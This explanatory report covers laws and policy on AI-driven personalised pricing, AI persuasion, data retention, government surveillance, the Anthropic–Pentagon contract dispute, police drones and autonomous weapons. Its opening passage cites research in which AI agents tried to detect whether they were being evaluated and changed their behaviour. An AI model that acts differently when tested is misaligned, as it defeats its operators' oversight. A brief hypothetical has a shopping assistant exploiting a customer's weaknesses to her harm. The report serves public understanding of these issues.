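An operator can run copies of an AI system through the same day 3,000 times to see what it does, which an employer cannot do with a worker. If the system misbehaves in one run in 1,000, there is a 95 per cent chance that 3,000 independent runs will include at least one case. The operator can also change one detail, such as a customer's income, and compare the results. This could reveal the grocer's midnight price rise without anyone reading the model's parameters.

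These tests work only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Rauba and colleagues cite research in which AI agents tried to work out whether they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. Operators can look inside a system for signs of this, which no employer can do with a worker's brain, but they may not recognise what they find.

An operator can pause an AI system without understanding it. A company that suspects a fault can switch back to an older version while engineers investigate, and retire the new one if they confirm the fault. But this gets harder as the company relies more on the system. If the system sets prices, orders stock and answers customers, pausing it for a day on a vague suspicion may cost more than managers will accept. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer pause or retire every copy, because it doesn't control the copies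 on other people's computers.

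## Which rules could stop companies exploiting the gap?

Better control of an AI system helps customers only if the operator has a reason to use that control for their benefit. A grocer's managers may test their pricing software thoroughly, find that it charges people more after midnight, and leave it running because it makes money. Lawmakers can give companies a reason to help customers by requiring notices, banning some uses of personal data, limiting what companies keep, or making them act in their customers' interests. Most of these laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. From what is known so far, notices probably protect people least, and bans on personalised prices work only if they also control who can get a discount.

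### A notice beside the price

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A business that sets a customer's price with an algorithm using her personal data must display "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" with the price. Customers may have noticed the message in a food delivery app, according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*. The law exempts insurers, regulated financial firms and some transport and delivery services that use location to price trips, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Fines can reach $1,000 per violation, with no limit on the total, according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*. But the attorney general must first warn a company and give it a chance to correct the problem, according to *New York's Algorithmic Pricing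 Disclosure Act Takes Effect* (2025).

Suppose a shop uses personal data to charge a third of its customers $2.99 for a box of corn flakes, a third $3.49 and a third $3.69, and shows them all the same notice. A shopper who pays $3.69 is charged 30 cents more than the average and 70 cents more than the lowest price, but she can't learn either figure from the notice, or tell whether her data raised or lowered her price. If a cautious company puts the notice on every price in its app, she also can't tell which prices it personalised. The law would probably not have required any notice for Instacart's price tests, because the company says it assigned those prices at random.

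Connecticut will require a more informative notice from July 2027: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The requirement will apply to online sales by businesses that the state's ban on personalised retail prices does not cover. Customers will then know that their data raised the price, but not by how much.

The OECD tested notices about personalised prices in a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile, published in 2021. The notices had little effect on whether people recognised a personalised price and no significant effect on what they bought. Companies might still drop a practice they would be embarrassed to admit. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which sponsored a California bill on personalised pricing, said in KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026) that shoppers might leave if a shop admitted giving them 5 per cent off because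 it knew they needed nappies. The laboratory results give her prediction little support.

A notice also works only if someone reads it. In January 2026, Google introduced a standard that lets AI agents collect live prices from retailers, including discounts and loyalty data. Swant (2026), in *Big Tech’s AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for ‘Surveillance Pricing’ Laws*, found it unclear whether New York's law covers prices that pass between two agents without a person seeing them. Google told Swant that it forbids merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that its pilot of special offers provides only discounts. Shoppers would still not learn why some of them get an offer and others don't.

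The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies display notices. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have made every generative AI platform warn users that its output might be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she thought the bill could violate free-speech protections because it would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. A notice about a specific price is much narrower and may be easier to defend.

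A more useful notice would show a personalised price next to the price most people pay. The law would have to define the comparison price strictly, or a shop could choose one that makes the personalised price look better, as with the crossed-out "original" prices on Instacart.

### Where the bans stand

State and federal lawmakers introduced more than 100 bills on data-driven pricing in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026). The table shows where the main bans stood in late 2026. The starting dates and terms of the state laws come mostly from Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, and those of New York City's bill come from Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026).

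| Place | What the ban covers | Status | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Higher personal prices for untaxed food, at large food shops and delivery services | In force since 1 October 2026 | Attorney general |
| Connecticut | Retail sales and deliveries from food shops | Starts 1 July 2027 | Attorney general |
| New Jersey | Groceries, including household goods and pet food | Starts 1 August 2027 | Attorney general and customers |
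| New York City | Most goods and services | Council passed it on 12 November; starts a year after the mayor signs | City |
| New York State | Most goods and services | Legislature passed it in June; awaiting the governor's decision | Attorney general |

New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing, two months after Seattle became the first US city to do so (Common Dreams, *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the ban. Governor Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on the state's bill, the One Fair Price Act. California's bill passed both houses, but the Assembly did not hold the final vote before the session ended at midnight (Novak, 2026, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*).

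All five bans in the table cover only prices, so they would not help a ride-hailing driver who suspects that an algorithm has calculated the lowest pay he will accept. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill that covered both prices and wages.

The FTC proposed a weaker approach in its draft enforcement policy of 19 August 2026. The agency says it has no authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, but that a business may break the law if it fails to tell customers how it uses their data to set a price. A federal duty to disclose this would have many of the same limits as New York's notice. Congress could also weaken the state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and DLA Piper (2026) lists this among the reasons the final form of the pricing laws is uncertain.

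### The price a discount starts from

Withholding a discount can have the same effect as charging more, as Inside Retail points out, so every ban has to specify which discounts a shop can still offer.

Maryland bans only higher personal prices, and it allows promotional offers, loyalty schemes and special prices for customers who agree to hand over data. The shop in the earlier example, which charges four groups of customers 12.5, 25, 50 and 75 cents, could make 75 cents its standard price and call the other three prices discounts. Its customers would then pay the same as before, without anyone paying more than the standard price. In *Maryland Gets Crabby with Surveillance Pricing* (2026), BCLP doubts whether the law will amount to a ban in practice.

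New Jersey's rule is harder to evade. It covers any use of personal data to raise or lower a price, except for reasonable differences in cost and certain discounts. Shops must publish who qualifies for a discount and give it to everyone who does. Shoppers can then see what they would have to do to pay less, which New York's notice leaves out.

New York City would let a business base discounts on a customer's purchases from that business, as long as it did not combine them with any other data about her. This would stop a shop from mixing her receipts with her browsing history or a broker's estimate of her income. But the seller in Acquisti and Varian's model uses only purchase history, so it could try to claim the exemption by calling its lower price a discount for people who have not bought recently. Ten years of grocery receipts are also a detailed record of a customer, even without a broker's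 data.

Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* points out that bans can also have drawbacks for customers, because they may rule out personal coupons that lead to extra sales. Uber argues that New York City's ban will make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers and compete with national chains.

A ban's effect on shoppers depends on how finely the shop sorts them. If the shop knows only whether each person would pay more or less than 50 cents, it charges 50 cents to the half who would pay more and 25 cents to the rest. Under a ban everyone faces a price of 50 cents, so a quarter of all shoppers stop buying and nobody pays less. If the shop sorts people into four groups, a ban raises consumer surplus overall, but only the quarter willing to pay the most benefit, saving 25 cents each, while three-eighths of all shoppers stop buying.

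Supporters of the bans sometimes overstate what personal data is worth to companies. In Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*, the sponsors of New York State's bill write that ZipRecruiter's profits rose by 84 per cent when it used data about its customers to set prices. Dubé and Misra's results imply a rise of about that size, but most of it came from replacing a $99 price with a more profitable single price for everyone, which the bill would still allow.

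### Catching a company that breaks the ban

A $1,000 fine would make a 70-cent overcharge unprofitable on average if the city caught more than about one violation in 1,430. The difficulty is finding violations. A shopper can spot some price differences alone. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes shoppers who found a television for $499 on Target's app inside the shop and for $599 in its car park. But a shopper can't see what price she would get without her purchase history.

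New York City's bill would let customers ask a business what personal data it considered in setting a price, and how, even when the price was a lawful personalised discount. It would also let the city demand the company's pricing data. Uber drivers in Britain used a broader right to see their own data to give researchers the records of 1.5 million trips, so a right of access can produce evidence that no individual could gather alone.

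Maryland cannot take action over a violation if the company corrects it within 45 days of a warning. A shop could therefore overcharge until it received a warning, then stop and pay nothing for that violation. New Jersey lets customers sue for three times their loss, but that is only $2.10 on a 70-cent overcharge, so few people would bother unless they could combine their claims. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that it is unclear how a court would calculate a customer's loss.

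The bans may also face challenges in court. A federal court in New York has blocked the state's ban on rent-setting algorithms and treated price recommendations as commercial speech. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz thinks New York City's restrictions on advertising personalised offers and on processing data to set them could be vulnerable to the same reasoning.

### When persuasion becomes illegal

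A pricing law does not cover an AI assistant that persuades a customer to pay the normal price for something she doesn't need. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering this. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another clause bans systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

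The threshold of significant harm excludes most of the losses an informed seller is likely to cause. Overselling one dinner would almost certainly not count. A long series of small losses might, because the Act's preamble recognises harm that builds up over time. Someone who overpaid by 70 cents a week would lose $364 in ten years, but a court could easily decide that this was too little. In that case, a company could take the same amount from each of ten million people and gain $3.64 billion without causing significant harm to any of them.

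The list of vulnerabilities also has gaps. It covers a child or a person in extreme poverty, but probably not the hotel guest on his way to a funeral. A shopping assistant might also learn from old conversations that a customer gives in when she is tired, a weakness that only its records reveal. A regulator could still use the clause on manipulation, but it would have to show that the system impaired her decision and that she would otherwise have decided differently. The company holds most of the records the regulator would need to show this.

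A lower threshold would catch more exploitation but also more ordinary selling. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI systems changed people's minds mainly by producing many claims quickly, which is hard to distinguish from giving a thorough answer. A rule against false claims would be easier to apply, since regulators can check claims one by one. But it would still let an assistant select true facts that favour the seller, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model chooses which tests to run.

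### Limits on what companies keep

Laws can also reduce the data that companies hold in the first place. California's deletion right currently covers only information that a business collected directly from a customer. From 1 January 2027 it will also cover information about the customer from other sources, according to Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026). In August 2026 the state also opened a platform that sends a single deletion request to more than 500 registered data brokers. Brokers have had to process these requests every 45 days, and a new law cuts that to 30.

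These rules make it easier for people to delete their data, which used to require finding and writing to each broker. They cannot bring back copies that a broker has already sold. A ban on sales can prevent such copies, and Connecticut has banned the sale of precise location data since 1 October 2026, as National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) reports. California's legislature passed a bill to ban the sale and sharing of all sensitive personal information, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as "a step too far".

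Another weakness of deletion by choice, which a general limit avoids, is that deleting a record can itself reveal how much someone would pay. Suppose that in the shop with four groups, only the people who would pay more than 75 cents delete their records. The shop will soon notice that people without a record tend to pay the most, so it will keep charging them 75 cents. If everybody deletes their records, the shop has to go back to a single price of 50 cents. Deletion therefore protects people better when many others, who would pay different amounts, also delete their records.

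A purpose limit lets a company keep data but restricts how the company can use it. When a shop in New Jersey uses personal data to give a permitted discount, it will need the customer's consent to use that data for anything else. This would matter most for facts that a company can learn only by combining records, such as a customer's plan to move house. It would also prevent useful warnings, such as that two medicines bought in different departments should not be taken together. People outside the company can't easily tell whether it keeps the records separate.

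Dorri and Zwick propose that AI assistants should forget by design. Engineers could set an expiry date for conversations, let old ones fade, or try to remove what a model has learned from them. Dorri and Zwick also suggest keeping an assistant's memory of one part of a user's life separate from the rest, and giving users as much access to the record as the company has.

How much forgetting protects users would depend on how it is done. If a system only ranks old conversations lower in its searches, the assistant will seem to forget while the company can still find every word. Forgetting can also harm users, such as a customer who complained in May and needs proof of it in December. Equal access would give her a copy of the conversation and narrow the gap in memory, although the company could still analyse her conversations alongside those of millions of other people.

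### An assistant that owes its user loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a broader duty in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, has a legal duty to act in another person's interest. Patients and clients have to reveal private facts to people whose work they cannot easily check, and Balkin argued that users of large online services are in a similar position. He would let these companies earn money from advertising but not use what users entrust to them against those users. He also thought courts would accept this more readily than a general limit on speech, because they already let the law restrict what professionals do with their clients' secrets.

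In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen replied that a doctor's interests may sometimes conflict with a patient's, but a company funded by targeted advertising has a conflict built into its business, because it earns more by gathering more data and holding people's attention longer. Its directors also owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen worried that a vague duty of loyalty would leave this business model in place and draw effort away from breaking up or restructuring dominant companies.

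Balkin has answered that directors must obey the law even when this costs shareholders money, so a statute could require them to put users first. That deals with the legal conflict, but the practical objection is stronger, because a company would have to make thousands of small decisions that reduce its revenue, and outsiders would see few of them.

The conflict is clearest when a seller pays for the assistant. Suppose two phone plans suit a customer equally well, one at $40 a month and the other at $60, and the assistant's operator earns $5 if she picks the cheaper plan and $30 if she picks the more expensive one. A loyal assistant would recommend the $40 plan. It would also choose its questions to learn what she needs, not to find a reason to sell her more. A rule against lying would not require the assistant to do either of these things.

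An auditor could test for this kind of loyalty more easily in software than in a salesperson. The auditor would run the same conversation many times, swap the two commissions, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the assistant is serving whoever pays the commission. The test wouldn't reveal every kind of disloyalty, because a seller could leave cheaper products out of the catalogue the assistant searches.

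Loyalty on price is harder. Once the customer has chosen a product, every dollar she saves is a dollar less for the seller, so one assistant cannot get the best price for both. It could hide the most she would pay from the seller's pricing software, as a buyer's estate agent is supposed to hide it from the seller. Walmart's promise that Sparky will not raise prices in response to what customers share comes close to this, and a duty of loyalty would let a court enforce it. But if this duty made free assistants less profitable, companies might start to charge for them, and people on low incomes would be the most likely to go without.

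### Bargaining together and using one's own agent

Customers could also gain some power. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people who produce information form organisations to negotiate with AI companies over its use. Because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever can collect and process the most of it. An organisation could withhold all its members' data until a company agreed to pay, report how it used the data, or accept limits on what it built.

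Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that this would not break competition laws against sellers agreeing on prices. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have much political influence and rules are hard to coordinate between countries. They don't think open models would be enough either, since the best closed models may stay ahead and people need money to profit from open ones.

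The case is strongest for journalists and researchers, whose new work a company cannot get elsewhere. It is weaker for shoppers, because a company can learn how people generally behave from only some of their records. In the Dutch study of births, the best model improved little with data on more than 100,000 people. A grocer with 100 million customers would still have data on 100,000 of them if 99.9 per cent withheld theirs. An organisation of shoppers would have more power over the use of its members' files, because a grocer cannot target an individual without some information about her. But the organisation would then hold a lot of data about its members, and they would need protection from it too.

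A right to use one's own agent would stop sellers from blocking software that shops on a customer's behalf. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a browser agent that made purchases on Amazon's site for its users. If sellers had to allow these agents, an agent could compare the prices offered with and without the customer's account. Thousands of agents could also share the prices they saw, which would show each shopper what others pay. Consumer Reports and its partners needed hundreds of volunteers to compare shoppers' prices on Instacart.

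Sellers have some legitimate reasons to keep out automated visitors, which can overload a site or commit fraud. Sellers could also quote agents a different price, so the right would probably need a rule against that. Anthropic's market experiment showed that people with weaker agents tend to get worse deals without seeming to notice.

Public computing capacity would help people investigating on shoppers' behalf more than shoppers themselves. A shopper can already afford to have a model read her purchase history. A regulator or university would need far more computing power to test a pricing system with millions of invented customers, and public data centres could provide it. The investigators would still need the company's permission to run the tests.

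### What AI developers have to reveal

Other laws require the companies that build the most capable models to disclose safety information. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports.

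Before these laws, outsiders depended on what each developer chose to publish. Now they can compare a company's conduct with its written plan, and officials hear about incidents that a company might have kept quiet. California also requires developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. This gives officials, though not the public, some information about systems that nobody outside the company can use.

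In each case the developer still writes its own account. California passed two laws in 2026 that could help outsiders check such accounts. According to National Law Review, one has a state agency oversee "independent verification organizations", and the other has the agency create a registry of AI auditors. Outsiders will learn little from these laws unless developers have to hire such an auditor and give it enough access to run its own tests.

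Voluntary commitments could give outsiders more access than the laws do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. If a company allows it, evaluators working inside might be able to see how much computing power the company uses for itself and who benefits.

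These rules would not tell a shopper why her corn flakes cost $3.69, because they cover AI developers and catastrophic risks, not a grocer that overcharges her by 70 cents. She would learn more from New York City's right to ask which data the grocer used.

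## Which rules could limit governments and armed forces?

New York City's bill would let a shopper ask a grocer which data it used to set her price, but she could not expect an intelligence agency to tell her which data it used about her. The law limits governments mainly when they obtain a record. For example, an agency may need a warrant to demand someone's phone data. Once it lawfully holds that person's phone data, number-plate sightings and old forum comments, few rules stop it from combining them, and AI adds most of its power at that stage. American courts have begun to treat obtaining a long enough record of a person's movements as a search in itself, but agencies can avoid those rulings by buying data. Limits on police drones depend largely on local policy, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

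### When a record becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. If something counts as a search, police usually need a warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For decades, courts held that police were not conducting a search when they watched someone in public or got records from a company she had given them to.

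In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, holding that police need a warrant to demand seven days of a person's phone location data. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of this data from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies without a warrant. It placed his phone near particular masts at 12,898 moments, about 100 a day. A single moment reveals little, since anyone in the street could have seen him, but no police force could have followed him everywhere for four months. The companies also kept similar records on all their customers, so police could reconstruct his past movements even though they hadn't suspected him at the time. In June 2026, the Court extended the rule to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, according to Just Security's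 *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

In 2021 the Fourth Circuit applied *Carpenter* to Baltimore's aerial programme and held that police carry out a search when they access its accumulated record of people's movements. Baltimore had argued that each person appeared only as a dot and that police may lawfully photograph a city from the air. The court answered that police could work out whose dot it was, for instance by following it home, and that several weeks of daytime tracks would reveal people's habits even though the aircraft did not fly at night. It therefore treated the accumulated record differently from any single photograph.

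That last point makes the ruling unusually relevant to AI, because it limits what data police may look at after they have collected it. But the ruling binds courts in only five states and concerns only people's movements. The court also distinguished long-term tracking from brief surveillance, so a drone that films one emergency call probably falls outside the ruling. An official who combines the electricity bills, car registration and forum comments of Maria, the woman with the weather app, might learn as much about her as from a week of location data, and courts have not settled when combining such records becomes a search.

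### Buying what police would need a warrant to demand

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern data that the government forces a company to hand over. Agencies maintain that they do not need a warrant for data they buy, as Just Security explains. An official who needs a warrant to demand a week of Maria's movements from her phone company may therefore be able to buy five years of them from a broker. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

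The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in mid-2026. Because this approach bans buying only data that would require a warrant, *Chatrie* should extend the ban to location records covering shorter periods. Agencies could still buy records that need no warrant and combine them. State bans on selling location data, such as Connecticut's, instead reduce what brokers can sell.

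The intelligence agencies have had their own rules for purchased data since 2024, but each agency decides which of its datasets are sensitive. It must consider whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, or shows the "pattern of life" of more than a trivial number of people over a long period. The rules don't define either of these phrases, and they don't list location data as sensitive. They also seem poorly suited to AI, which can combine datasets. An agency that assesses its number-plate records, utility bills and web traffic separately could conclude that none of them shows a pattern of life, although a model that read all three together would find one.

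President Biden issued a memorandum in 2024 on the use of AI in national security. The Trump administration rescinded it on 5 June 2026. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law, but leaves the details to a later framework.

### Anthropic's two limits

Because few laws limited the joining of records, the terms of a software contract became unusually important. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual.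 Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the department used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

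Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble purchased records into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought today's models were too unreliable to control them, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

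On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the department had relied on two different laws.

### Two courts, two answers

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the military had installed it. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She added that the department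 could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant. In the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary.

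The difference comes partly from the wording of the two laws, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains:

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the company's motive matter? | Yes, the law targets covert sabotage | No |
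| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Practical effect | Blocks the wider ban | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts |

Other federal agencies can therefore still use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for work outside the Pentagon. The Pentagon was already close to replacing Claude. Two weeks before the ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it planned to finish the move by that month.

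On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

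Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased records on much of the population. According to Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, the California ruling also did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

### Should a supplier set the limits?

In April 2026, after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. There is a good democratic argument for this view, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A supplier with different politics could use the same power to forbid operations that Congress had approved, or could change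 its terms during a war. Amodei accepted part of the argument, writing that the department makes military decisions and may choose suppliers that share its vision.

The argument is weaker where no law restricts the elected government. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But the government does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass surveillance, so "any lawful use" would permit the practice Amodei objected to.

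Even some of Anthropic's supporters consider a private contract a poor substitute for a statute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for which Guariglia writes, backed the company in court but does not want people to have to rely on companies to limit surveillance. The dispute shows several reasons why. The contract bound only one supplier, and ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that its rival OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The people the limits protected were not parties to the contract and would have struggled to enforce it. Anthropic also had to trust the Pentagon to observe the limits while they were in force.

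In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but the scope of that ban depends on whether analyzing purchased data counts as surveillance.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also make it harder to train AI systems to refuse orders, as soldiers sometimes have. If the department may exclude a model because its training stops it from doing what the department wants, the department could perhaps exclude one that refuses unlawful orders. A statute requiring such refusals would avoid this problem, since a supplier would be following the law rather than its own judgement.

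### Which drone rules cover the video?

Under a 2021 California law, local boards must decide in public whether police can use "military equipment", which includes drones. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* describes a packed meeting in San Francisco in October 2026, where residents asked for a warrant requirement. The police commission advanced a draft policy without one.

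A department that needs approval must explain its plans, and residents get a chance to ask whether the drones work. A February 2026 study from the University of California, Berkeley, found that first-responder drones can shorten response times, but found no evidence that they reduce the use of force or help police resolve more cases.

Sonoma County shows what can happen without a published policy. The county began using drones in 2019 to check compliance with property rules. ACLU investigators later found hundreds of warrantless searches of private gardens, homes and windows. The ACLU sued in 2025, and the county settled in September 2026, agreeing to get a warrant or consent before such inspections of residential property, to keep less data, and to tell residents if a drone had filmed their homes. The settlement did not resolve the wider question of whether the Constitution allows warrantless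 drone searches. The Supreme Court has allowed police to look down on private land from aircraft at lawful heights, but those cases involved crewed aircraft, which, unlike drones, cannot hover outside a bedroom window.

A rule can restrict when a drone flies, what happens to its video, or both:

| Rule | Limit on flights | Limit on stored video |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2021 law | Local board must approve drone use | Only if the local policy includes one |
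| San Francisco's draft policy | No random general surveillance | Deletion after 30 days, except for open investigations |
| Residents' proposal in San Francisco | Warrant | None |
| Sonoma County settlement | Warrant or consent for residential property inspections | Shorter storage |
| Knoxville's policy | No random patrols | Deletion after 15 days, except for evidence |
| Fourth Circuit's Baltimore ruling | None on brief flights | Warrant to access long-term tracking data |

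A limit on flights reduces how many people the police film, but they can still search the video years later unless a rule makes them delete it. If police had filmed the 2021 demonstration that Maria attended and deleted the video after 30 days, nobody could use it in 2026 to list who was there. The exception for investigations can undo this protection, as it did in Baltimore.

The rule also has to cover the data that software extracts from video before it is deleted. An hour of sharp video takes up about 11 gigabytes, but a list of 1,000 number plates with times and places takes up only about 50 kilobytes. A police department could delete every recording on schedule and still keep a searchable history of where people drove.

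Congress is considering limits on number-plate cameras, which raise this problem on a larger scale. Truthout's *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* reports that Flock Safety's cameras record about 20 billion images of vehicles a month. In Lenexa, Kansas, police investigating an activist over petty vandalism used plate readers to follow the activist's grocery trips. The activist had criticised city officials in a newspaper. The Ban Flock Act, introduced in October 2026, would end federal use of the cameras and withhold some federal grants from places that do not prohibit them. Congress could still permit particular uses later, with conditions such as deletion after 48 hours. At Flock's current rate, a 48-hour limit would leave about 1.3 billion images on file at any time, rather than the 20 billion under a 30-day limit. A competing Republican bill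 would let police keep using the cameras under new restrictions.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The European Union's AI Act, which restricts what companies and police can do with AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as public agencies. If police later use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The boundary therefore depends on what counts as national security, which EU treaties leave to each member state.

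Armed forces must still obey international humanitarian law, which requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains why autonomous weapons make this difficult. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets by comparing what its sensors detect with a stored description. The person who activated it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A commander can hardly judge whether an attack will cause disproportionate harm without knowing where it will happen.

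Countries have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Experts have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

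Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates replaced "negotiate" with "develop" after some objected. The month before, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty without the main military powers, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

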